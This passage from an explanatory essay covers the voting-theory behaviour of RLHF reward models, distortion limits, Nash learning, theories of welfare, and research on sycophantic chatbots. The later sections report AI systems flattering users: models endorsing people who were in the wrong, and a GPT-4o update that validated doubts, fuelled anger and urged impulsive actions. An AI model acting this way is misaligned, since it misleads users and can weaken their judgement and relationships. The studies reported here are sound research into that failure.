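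The variable $z$ can stand for a momentary error, the criterion an annotator had in mind, or the annotator's identity. Voting theory applies most directly when $z$ is the annotator's identity and people disagree because they want different things.

### Why the fit is a Borda count

The rule takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda. Suppose developers draw the responses for their comparisons from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The Borda score of a response $y$ is how often it would beat an opponent $w$ drawn from the same distribution:

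$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[P(y \succ w)\big].$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for RLHF that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by this number, and Halpern and colleagues give a shorter proof. It assumes unlimited data, so that the true share $P$ is known for every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The fit then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,w \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[P(y \succ w)\,\ln \sigma\big(r(y) - r(w)\big)\big].$$

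At the minimum, the slope with respect to each score $r(y)$ is zero. Working out that slope gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(w)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(y \succ w)\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for $y$, so the fit gets every response's average right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. If we define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{w}[\sigma(t - r(w))]$, the equation becomes $f(r(y)) = \text{Borda}(y)$, with the same $f$ for every response. Since $f$ always increases with $t$, a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward.

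Real reward models use the same weights to score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. For some populations, the best fit ranks a response below one that every annotator liked less, which no sensible voting rule allows. This happens when other comparisons depend on the same weights and contribute more to the total loss. It cannot happen when each response has its own score that can be adjusted independently.

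### A small gain for many and a large loss for a few

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value an answer with the grant information ($A$) at 0.9 and an answer without it ($B$) at 1.0. The other 20% value $A$ at 1.0 and $B$ at 0. If everyone picks the answer they value more, $B$ wins 80% of the comparisons, but the average utilities are

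$$A:\; 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.92, \qquad B:\; 0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.80.$$

The reward model scores $B$ higher by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the penalty weight is 0.1 and both answers were equally likely before training, the trained policy mentions the grant about once in a million answers.

The fit goes wrong because a Borda score doesn't measure how much anyone gains or loses. It is the average of the response's percentile in each person's ranking. With only two answers, a drop from 1.0 to 0.9 counts as much as a drop from 1.0 to 0. This can also be an advantage, since it keeps a small group with extreme preferences from deciding everything.

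Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, and if a mild technical condition holds. The grant example violates the same-distribution condition because users disagree far more about $B$ than about $A$.

A better method of fitting rewards to the votes can't solve the problem in general, because groups of annotators with very different average rewards can produce the same vote shares. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that any method's estimate of the average rewards can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with two annotators, two responses and perfectly representative data.

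### Responses that are nearly copies

A Borda score also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses $A, B, C$ and 40% rank them $B, C, A$, where $C$ is a slightly worse rewording of $B$.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

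$B$ gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer $A$ to everything else. Without $C$, only the comparison between $A$ and $B$ remains, and $A$ wins. With $C$ in the data, $B$ scores about 0.31 higher than $A$, and a policy that starts with equal odds and trains with a penalty weight of 0.1 gives $B$ about 95% of the time. Without $C$, the same procedure gives $A$ 98% of the time.

Nobody ranks $B$ last, but only because the options include a poor copy of it. Defenders of the Borda count can therefore make only a weak case that $B$ is a good compromise. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule tends to pick broadly acceptable options, and report the classic complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

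The reversal requires annotators to notice consistently that $C$ is worse, since $B$ has to beat it more than 80% of the time. But adding a copy that nobody can tell from the original can also change the winner. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer $Y$ to $X$, while $X$ beats a third response $Z$ 80% of the time and $Y$ beats $Z$ 68% of the time. $X$ has the higher average win rate, 62.5% against 61.5% for $Y$. Adding an exact copy of $Y$ puts $Y$ ahead by 57.7% to 56.7%, because $X$ is now compared twice with the response that most annotators prefer to it.

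Language models often produce such copies because they tend to phrase the same answer in many ways. Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the response space that lies closest to it. The two copies of $Y$ then split one weight between them, and $X$ leads again. In a case study with AI annotators and a single prompt, adding near-copies changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

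The weights depend on how someone chooses to measure the distance between texts. The guarantee also assumes that people split almost evenly between nearly identical responses. In the first example, everyone prefers $B$ to $C$. Even if $B$ and $C$ share one weight, $B$ still beats $A$ by 0.575 to 0.55.

### Majority labels and dishonest votes

Many developers collect several judgements for each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the $A, B, C$ example, $A$ beats both $B$ and $C$, so it comes first whether or not $C$ is included. In the grant example, majority labels make the problem worse because they turn an 80% vote into a unanimous one.

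This holds only if the label reflects the majority of the whole population, but developers usually ask only a few people. With three annotators per pair, a 60% majority wins the label 65% of the time, and $B$ still beats $A$ in the $A, B, C$ example, by 0.676 to 0.648. With five annotators per pair, $A$ wins by 0.683 to 0.659. The number of annotators may look like a routine quality control decision, but it can change which answer the assistant gives.

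Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can also gain by lying under a Borda count. The 60% who want $A$ could claim to prefer $C$ to $B$. If slightly more than a third of them do, $B$ wins fewer than 80% of its comparisons with $C$, its Borda score drops below 0.6, and $A$ comes first. A contractor who sees one pair at a time would struggle to work this out, but an organised group of users who vote on a chatbot's answers might manage it. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), another team has proposed a learning method, the Median-of-MLEs, that leaves annotators little to gain by lying.

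### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a quantity from voting theory called distortion. They give every person utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each of them chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula of their own, $\sigma\big(k\,[u(A) - u(B)]\big)$, with the same reliability number $k$ for everyone. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility that people get from a policy $\pi$. The distortion of a training method is the worst ratio it can produce in any population:

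$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})}.$$

A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best policy. In the grant example, the ratio for that one population is $0.92/0.80 = 1.15$.

The number $k$ matters because how often people err reflects how much they care. Suppose the students in the grant example choose by this formula. With $k = 1$, the 80% who slightly prefer $B$ choose almost at random, while the other 20% choose $A$ 73% of the time. $B$ then gets only 47% of the votes, so $A$, the better answer, wins. With $k = 10$, everyone chooses more reliably and $B$ wins with 58%, so more careful annotators lead to a worse policy here.

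If each person contributes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

however many people take part. The proof uses a population in which every vote is a tie. For $k = 5$, let just under 20% of people value $A$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value $A$ at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses $A$ and the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so all pairs split evenly. $A$ is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but the data look the same whichever response is the special one. If there are many responses, any method will almost certainly miss it.

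Gölz and colleagues proved that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this expression. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the limit for large $k$ to twice the expression and proved the same limit for the Copeland rule. The last column below uses whichever of the two limits is lower.

| $k$ | How often people choose a perfect response over a worthless one | Distortion that no method can avoid | Upper limit for Borda |
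|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.0 |

A value of 5 is plausible, since it describes someone who picks a worthless response over a perfect one about once in 150 comparisons. But distortion describes the worst possible population, so these figures don't predict results for ordinary users. Asking each person for more than one comparison also helps. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under mild conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of preference types.

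### When RLHF is a decent utilitarian method

These limits for Borda apply to a policy that can always give the top-scoring response. RLHF has to keep the policy close to the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $k$.

A simplified version of their example has $k = 10$ and a starting model that writes $A$ and $B$ equally often but never $C$. Nearly all the comparisons involve $C$, perhaps because the responses being compared came from a different model. Too few compare $A$ with $B$ directly to affect the fit much. Of every 2,000 people, 1,999 value $A$ at 0.1, $B$ at 0 and $C$ at 1. The remaining person values $B$ at 1 and both $A$ and $C$ at 0.

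Both $A$ and $B$ nearly always lose to $C$, but that one person's votes give $B$ slightly more wins (0.055%, compared with 0.037% for $A$). The fitted reward is therefore 0.38 higher for $B$ than for $A$. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy gives $B$ 98% of the time, although $A$ is worth 0.1 on average and $B$ only 0.0005. The reward model's scores reflect how each answer does against $C$, which the policy never writes, and they rank the two answers the policy does write in the wrong order.

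In 2026 a reply came from Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They prove that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $k$, the best possible rate, under two conditions:

- Developers clip the rewards, meaning that they cut off extreme fitted scores before training the policy.
- The comparisons come from the starting model itself. As Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, state it, both responses in each pair must be independent draws from that model.

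The result also assumes $k \geq 1$ and unlimited comparisons. If the second condition fails, the distortion in what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime is roughly proportional to $kB$. Here $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. $B$ is about 4.6 if that ratio is at most 100, and about 13.8 if it is at most a million. In the example above, the starting model never writes $C$, so no finite $B$ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

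This is a good answer to the exponential result because it traces the damage to something developers can control. They can meet the first condition with a line of code and the second by collecting fresh comparisons from the model they are about to train, but many don't. Datasets that pair a large model's responses with a small model's, such as those behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, violate the second condition by design.

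The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes further and says the resulting model is nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The theorem doesn't support that for large $k$. Its bound matches the best possible bound only up to a constant factor, and with $k = 10$ even the best method gets no more than about a fifth of the achievable utility in some populations.

### Distributional preference learning

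The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of one score. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each response. If $A$ beats $B$, the loss is

$$-\ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values. The spread shows up in the pattern of wins. A response that some people love and others hate loses fairly often even to poor opponents and sometimes beats excellent ones, and a large $s$ explains both.

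The team tested this on HH-RLHF, which mixes comparisons about helpfulness with ones about harmlessness. They also collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other complied. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful. The "cautious" versions rank a response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution instead of the average.

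| Training data | Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categories | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categories, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

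The method was good at detecting hidden context without labels. In the version that estimates a mean and a spread, the text of the responses explained 89% of the estimated variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could treat a drop like this as a warning that annotators had been answering different questions.

The method worked as a safeguard only because of the cautious ranking. When they ranked responses by average score, both new models preferred the jailbroken response more often than the standard model did. With cautious ranking, the better of the two preferred it about half as often as the standard model did, but its helpfulness accuracy fell by two points. These results are for reward models, and an assistant trained on them might behave differently.

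Caution also changes whose preferences count. In the grant example, it would favour the answer that mentions the grant, because the other answer is worthless to a fifth of the students. But it would also favour an answer that everybody values at 0.1 over one that is perfect for 98% of people and worthless to 2%. Nor does caution make the averages more reliable. If the grant answers are the only two in the data, an 80% vote forces $\mu_B$ above $\mu_A$ whatever the spreads are.

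### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback does without scores for individual responses. Developers train a model that takes two responses and predicts how often people would prefer the first. They then train the policy against opponents made from its own earlier versions, aiming for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

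Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. With a single prompt and no drift penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other by a majority, the policy always gives that response. In the $A, B, C$ example, that response is $A$, with or without the rewording.

If response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by equal margins, the policy gives each response a third of the time. RLHF would score the three equally and leave the starting model unchanged, even if that model gave one of them 90% of the time.

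Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has exactly the lowest distortion in the table above, whatever the starting model, the limit on drift or the source of the comparisons. The argument is short. With $\ell = \big(\sigma(k) - \tfrac12\big)/k$, any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1 satisfy

$$\sigma\big(k(u - v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\leq\; k\left(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\right).$$

A Nash policy at least ties with every policy that the drift limit allows, including the one with the highest average utility. If we take $u$ from the Nash policy and $v$ from the best one, and average over people and responses, we get $0 \leq \tfrac14 U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) - \ell\,U(\pi_{\text{best}})$. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's, a bound that no method can beat. In the exponential example, Nash learning would pick $A$, since 73% of choices between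 $A$ and $B$ favour it, but it would need enough direct comparisons of the two to detect that majority.

Nash learning still doesn't account for how much people care. If students choose without error in the grant example, 80% prefer the answer without the grant, so Nash learning gives that answer every time. Without a drift penalty, even a 51% majority always gets its preferred answer. A penalty with weight $\tau$ reduces the majority's advantage. For two responses, the equilibrium multiplies the starting odds of $A$ by $e^{(P - 1/2)/\tau}$, where $P$ is the share who prefer $A$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and even starting odds, a 51% majority gets its answer 52% of the time and a unanimous one 99.3% of the time. The exponent is bounded, whereas a unanimous vote can push a Bradley–Terry score up without limit.

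With only two responses, this amounts to ordinary RLHF with $P - \tfrac12$ as the score gap. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) states more generally that Nash learning and RLHF lead to the same policy when a difference between two scores fully describes the payoffs and RLHF uses those scores. Nash learning is therefore useful mainly when preferences don't fit a single scale. It makes training more complicated because every response must be compared with another, and its target may be a random mixture, so two users with the same question can get conflicting answers. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of a response can affect a maximal lottery, although exact copies don't.

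### One policy for everyone

Even a perfect voting rule can't help much if people need different answers. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups that prefer opposite responses, where each group values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that takes each user's group into account can reach 1.

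Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, uses what a developer knows about a user to choose among policies. It aims to ensure that no group, even when groups overlap, would on average prefer any fixed policy to the one its members get. To test it, they took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, generated one comparison per person, and measured the distortion for whichever of six groups fared worst. The distortion was 1.08 for the new method and 1.28 for Nash learning, which trains a policy on the whole population's votes. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so the worst-off group did better with a random coffee than with Nash learning.

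The simulated coffee drinkers always chose the coffee they had rated higher, breaking ties at random. In theory, the distortion has no upper limit when people choose this way, but the policies lost about 7% to 22% of the achievable utility, which shows how far real preferences can be from the worst case. The policies also had to stay fairly close to an even mix of the four coffees, which limited how badly any of them could do.

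The guarantee covers only groups that a developer names in advance and whose members the system can recognise. In the college example, the chatbot would have to know which students come from low-income families.

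## When people prefer what does not benefit them

Suppose a college-advice chatbot could recognise every student from a low-income family and gave each one the answer that student would choose. Some could still end up worse off. A student might choose the answer that praises her application essay over the one that tells her to rewrite it, and then lose a place she would have won with a better essay. The chatbot would have acted on her real preference, without other people's preferences overriding it, but this would not have improved her welfare.

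### Welfare as getting what one wants

Some philosophers and many economists have held that preference and welfare are the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its pains. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists think some goods, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

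Desire theories became dominant with the rise of welfare economics, which evaluates policies by their effect on people's welfare. Choices are easier to observe than pleasure and pain, which are private and hard to compare. *Desire-fulfillment theory*, a chapter in a handbook on the philosophy of well-being, describes how economists first took preferences as a sign of welfare and later came to treat satisfied preferences as welfare itself. Preference data appeal to AI developers for the same practical reason: clicks are easy to record, and nobody has to decide what makes a life good.

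Even a desire theory gives flattery little support. One argument for the theory uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could make anyone experience writing a great novel. The machine wouldn't satisfy a person's desire to write one, because no novel would exist. The student likewise wants to write a good essay, and a chatbot that praises a weak essay only makes her believe she has written a good one. By clicking on the praise, she satisfies a small desire in a way that frustrates a larger one.

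### Misinformed, altruistic and adapted preferences

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two obvious reasons why people may prefer what does not benefit them. The first is false belief, as when someone who wrongly thinks that bed rest cures back pain prefers the answer that recommends it. The second is that people's preferences are not always about themselves. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, gives the example of a mildly hungry person who hands a sandwich to a famished stranger and stays hungry, despite getting what they wanted.

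People also adapt their preferences to the options they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can now stay in the monastery or work outside it as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he doesn't know what the other two lives are like, though one of them might have suited him better. Someone who has only ever used a flattering assistant is in a similar position when asked whether they would prefer a franker one.

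The number of desires a person satisfies doesn't measure how much they benefit either, because people can acquire desires that are not worth having. Derek Parfit imagined a free, harmless drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for more every morning. Someone who starts taking it will satisfy one more strong desire every day and gain nothing. Similarly, an app that creates an urge to check it and then satisfies that urge would look successful if its makers counted satisfied desires.

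### Harsanyi's true preferences

The usual response is to count only the preferences a person would have under better conditions. The economist John Harsanyi proposed an influential version of this in his essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He started from a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for that person. He accepted that people sometimes want things that are very bad for them, but thought this could only mean that such wants conflict with their own deeper preferences.

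He therefore distinguished *manifest* preferences, which show in behaviour, from *true* preferences. A person's true preferences are those they would have if they

- knew all the relevant facts,
- reasoned with the greatest possible care, and
- were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

Harsanyi also excluded true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice when adding up the good of society. A person might be fully informed and calm but still malicious, and Harsanyi thought that goodwill towards one person could never oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

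An annotator's click records a manifest preference. Developers can bring it somewhat closer to a true preference by giving annotators facts and more time. But nobody has all the relevant facts about a stranger's back, and a user in the middle of a quarrel is rarely in the best state of mind to choose.

The theory has difficulties even as an ideal. Suppose a brilliant mathematician knows all about her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her, while others take the case as a refutation. A more common problem is that people often lack the desires they would have if they knew more. If a novelist does not want harsh criticism today but would welcome it after learning how publishers work, giving it today satisfies no desire the novelist has. Anyone who says the criticism still benefits the novelist has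 abandoned the desire theory for an objective list theory that uses informed desire to find out what belongs on the list.

The encyclopedia adds an objection that goes back to Aristotle. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be a good thing to do, and it would be odd to say that it is good only because they want it. Hausman (2012) concludes that satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being, however informed and rational the preferences are. The view that it does still has supporters, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for a version of it.

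### One ordering for four jobs

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticised economists for using a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices (passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He wrote that a person who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

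Sen's main example of the difference is commitment, when people act on a principle or a loyalty even though they expect to be worse off. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes him as saying that choice may reflect a compromise among considerations "of which personal welfare may be just one". Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a difficult apology may want to do right by a friend even if they end up worse off themselves.

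Developers use a reward model's score in much the same four ways. They fit it to describe annotators' choices, then treat it as though it also expressed what users want, what is good for them and how an assistant ought to behave. Sen's argument is also a reason not to replace preference with welfare everywhere. An assistant that served only the user's welfare would advise against apologizing whenever it would leave the user worse off.

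### When a choice is good evidence

Hausman's alternative is to treat preferences as evidence of welfare, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of fever. On his account, as Hersch presents it, a person's choice is evidence of what is good for them under three conditions:

1. They have true beliefs about the options.
2. They are competent to judge what is good for them.
3. Their choice aims at their own good.

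This approach is attractive because it doesn't require settling which theory of welfare is correct. Hausman relies on platitudes to judge whether the conditions hold, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. If people choose sensibly when the platitudes make the better option clear, there is some reason to trust their choices in similar cases where the better option is unclear.

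Hersch objects that this gives choices no special status, because the same platitudes also support life-satisfaction surveys, life expectancy and many other measures. When these disagree with people's choices, Hausman's account gives no reason to side with the choices. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also argues that the evidential strategy is incomplete. But the three conditions are still a useful test for preference data, and some kinds of comparison meet them much better than others.

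| Choice | True beliefs about the options? | Competent judge? | Aims at the good of the person affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user runs two scripts and keeps the one that works | Yes, the user has seen both run | Usually | Yes |
| A contractor compares two answers about a stranger's back pain | Only in part, since the contractor knows nothing about the stranger's back | Rarely, without medical training | Only if the instructions ask for it |
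| A user picks the reply that takes their side in a quarrel | Doubtful, since the assistant has heard one side | Less so when angry | Perhaps, or the user may just want comfort |

The contractor's case fails the third condition as Hausman states it, because the contractor's own welfare is not at stake. The contractor's click can be evidence about the user only if the contractor is trying to judge what would benefit the user. The click is then like a lay expert's opinion, and its value depends on what the contractor knows about people in the user's situation.

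Users who judge their own conversations avoid that problem, but they still judge one reply at a time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, describe someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a perfectly good reply once, but repeated over several weeks it can keep the person from looking honestly at the relationship.

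Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first reassurance is worth 1 to the user and each later one is worth 0.1 less than the one before. The twelfth does slight harm, and after 21 the total benefit is back to zero. An annotator who sees a single exchange without its history would value each reassurance at 1.

### Sycophantic advice in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March), measured both what people thought of an assistant's replies and how the replies affected them. They first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

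The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. Readers had blamed the writer in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do.

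The table shows the effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Tone experiment (804 people) | Source experiment (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
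| Quality of the response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

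In the live chats, people who received sycophantic replies felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than those who received non-sycophantic ones. When people wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. A neutral tone did not protect people from this influence. They trusted replies less when they thought an AI rather than a human had written them, but were influenced just as much.

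The preference for the sycophantic chatbot was fairly weak. The confidence interval for quality in the live chats implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen sycophantic chat would be rated higher than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one about 59% of the time. Some preference datasets show a similarly modest lean towards agreeable responses.

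The experiments are less clear evidence of a loss of *welfare*. Participants reported their feelings and intentions, but the researchers did not track how the conflicts ended. An apology may benefit the other person more than the one who makes it, and some participants in the live chats may have had nothing to apologise for. The comparison reply disapproved of the user, so part of the effect may come from the disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because, they explain, readers often took neutral replies as tacit approval.

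### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

A second team, including two of the same researchers, did use a neutral comparison. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. All the chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic version actively affirmed the user's views. For the neutral version, the model drafted a reply and then removed any affirming language in a second pass. Some studies included a challenging version that pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

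People said they wanted emotional support and recognition mainly from friends and family, and less from an AI. But users rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one on both. They saw no significant difference in practical advice. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through.

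The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems with a chatbot in 12 sessions, and the others had no chatbot. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to the people close to them. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version, though they spent no less time with other people. A statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to a narrower gap between how well users felt the chatbot understood them and how well they felt people did.

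The gap of 0.19 points is small, and the team had registered this outcome as exploratory. Both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether either was less satisfied than it would have been without one. Despite fears that it would, sycophancy did not significantly affect intellectual humility or how well understood people felt by others, compared with the neutral version. The topics all involved possibly unwise actions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where flattery should do the most damage.

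In another study of 1,099 people, users of the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more after a single conversation about a conflict than users of the neutral version did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This strengthens the suspicion that the disapproving replies caused some of the effect in Cheng's *Science* experiments, although blame and willingness to apologise are different outcomes.

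In the last of the five studies, each of 500 participants had a short conversation with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, and the published test statistic implies that the other two got 25% and 20%. People who chose the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

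Extending the Bradley–Terry formula to three options makes these shares proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A policy that starts out equally likely to use each style and trains with a penalty weight of 0.1 would then use the sycophantic style 99.95% of the time, although 45% of the participants preferred one of the other two.

Whether the people who chose the chatbot chose badly depends on the theory of welfare. They felt better after each session and felt understood, which a hedonist would count in the chatbot's favour, after subtracting any loss of enjoyment in the rest of their social lives. On an objective-list theory that includes friendship, feeling understood by a program may count for little, and even a small loss of satisfaction with friends could matter more.

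### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In these studies, researchers told the models to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users though no one had asked it to. OpenAI later explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides praising users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

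OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

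Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and that each of three new signals scores the flattering reply 0.2 higher. A policy starts out equally likely to give either reply and is trained with a penalty weight of 0.1. If any one of the new signals is added, the honest reply still scores 0.3 higher overall, and the policy gives it 95% of the time. If all three are added, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher, and the policy gives the honest one 27% of the time.

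The usual checks before release looked good, and in A/B tests, where a small share of users get the new version, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's formal release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

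The rollout ended on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's personality or behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolates the thumbs-up signal. The case still rules out letting the people affected do the judging as a solution to the problem of distant annotators, because the people who pressed the buttons were judging their own conversations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

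### Alignment myopia

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, give this failure a name. Alignment myopia is a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. Their review sets short-term benefits against long-term risks in four areas:

| Area | What users gain at once | What may follow from long use |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort, faster work | Weaker skills and judgement |
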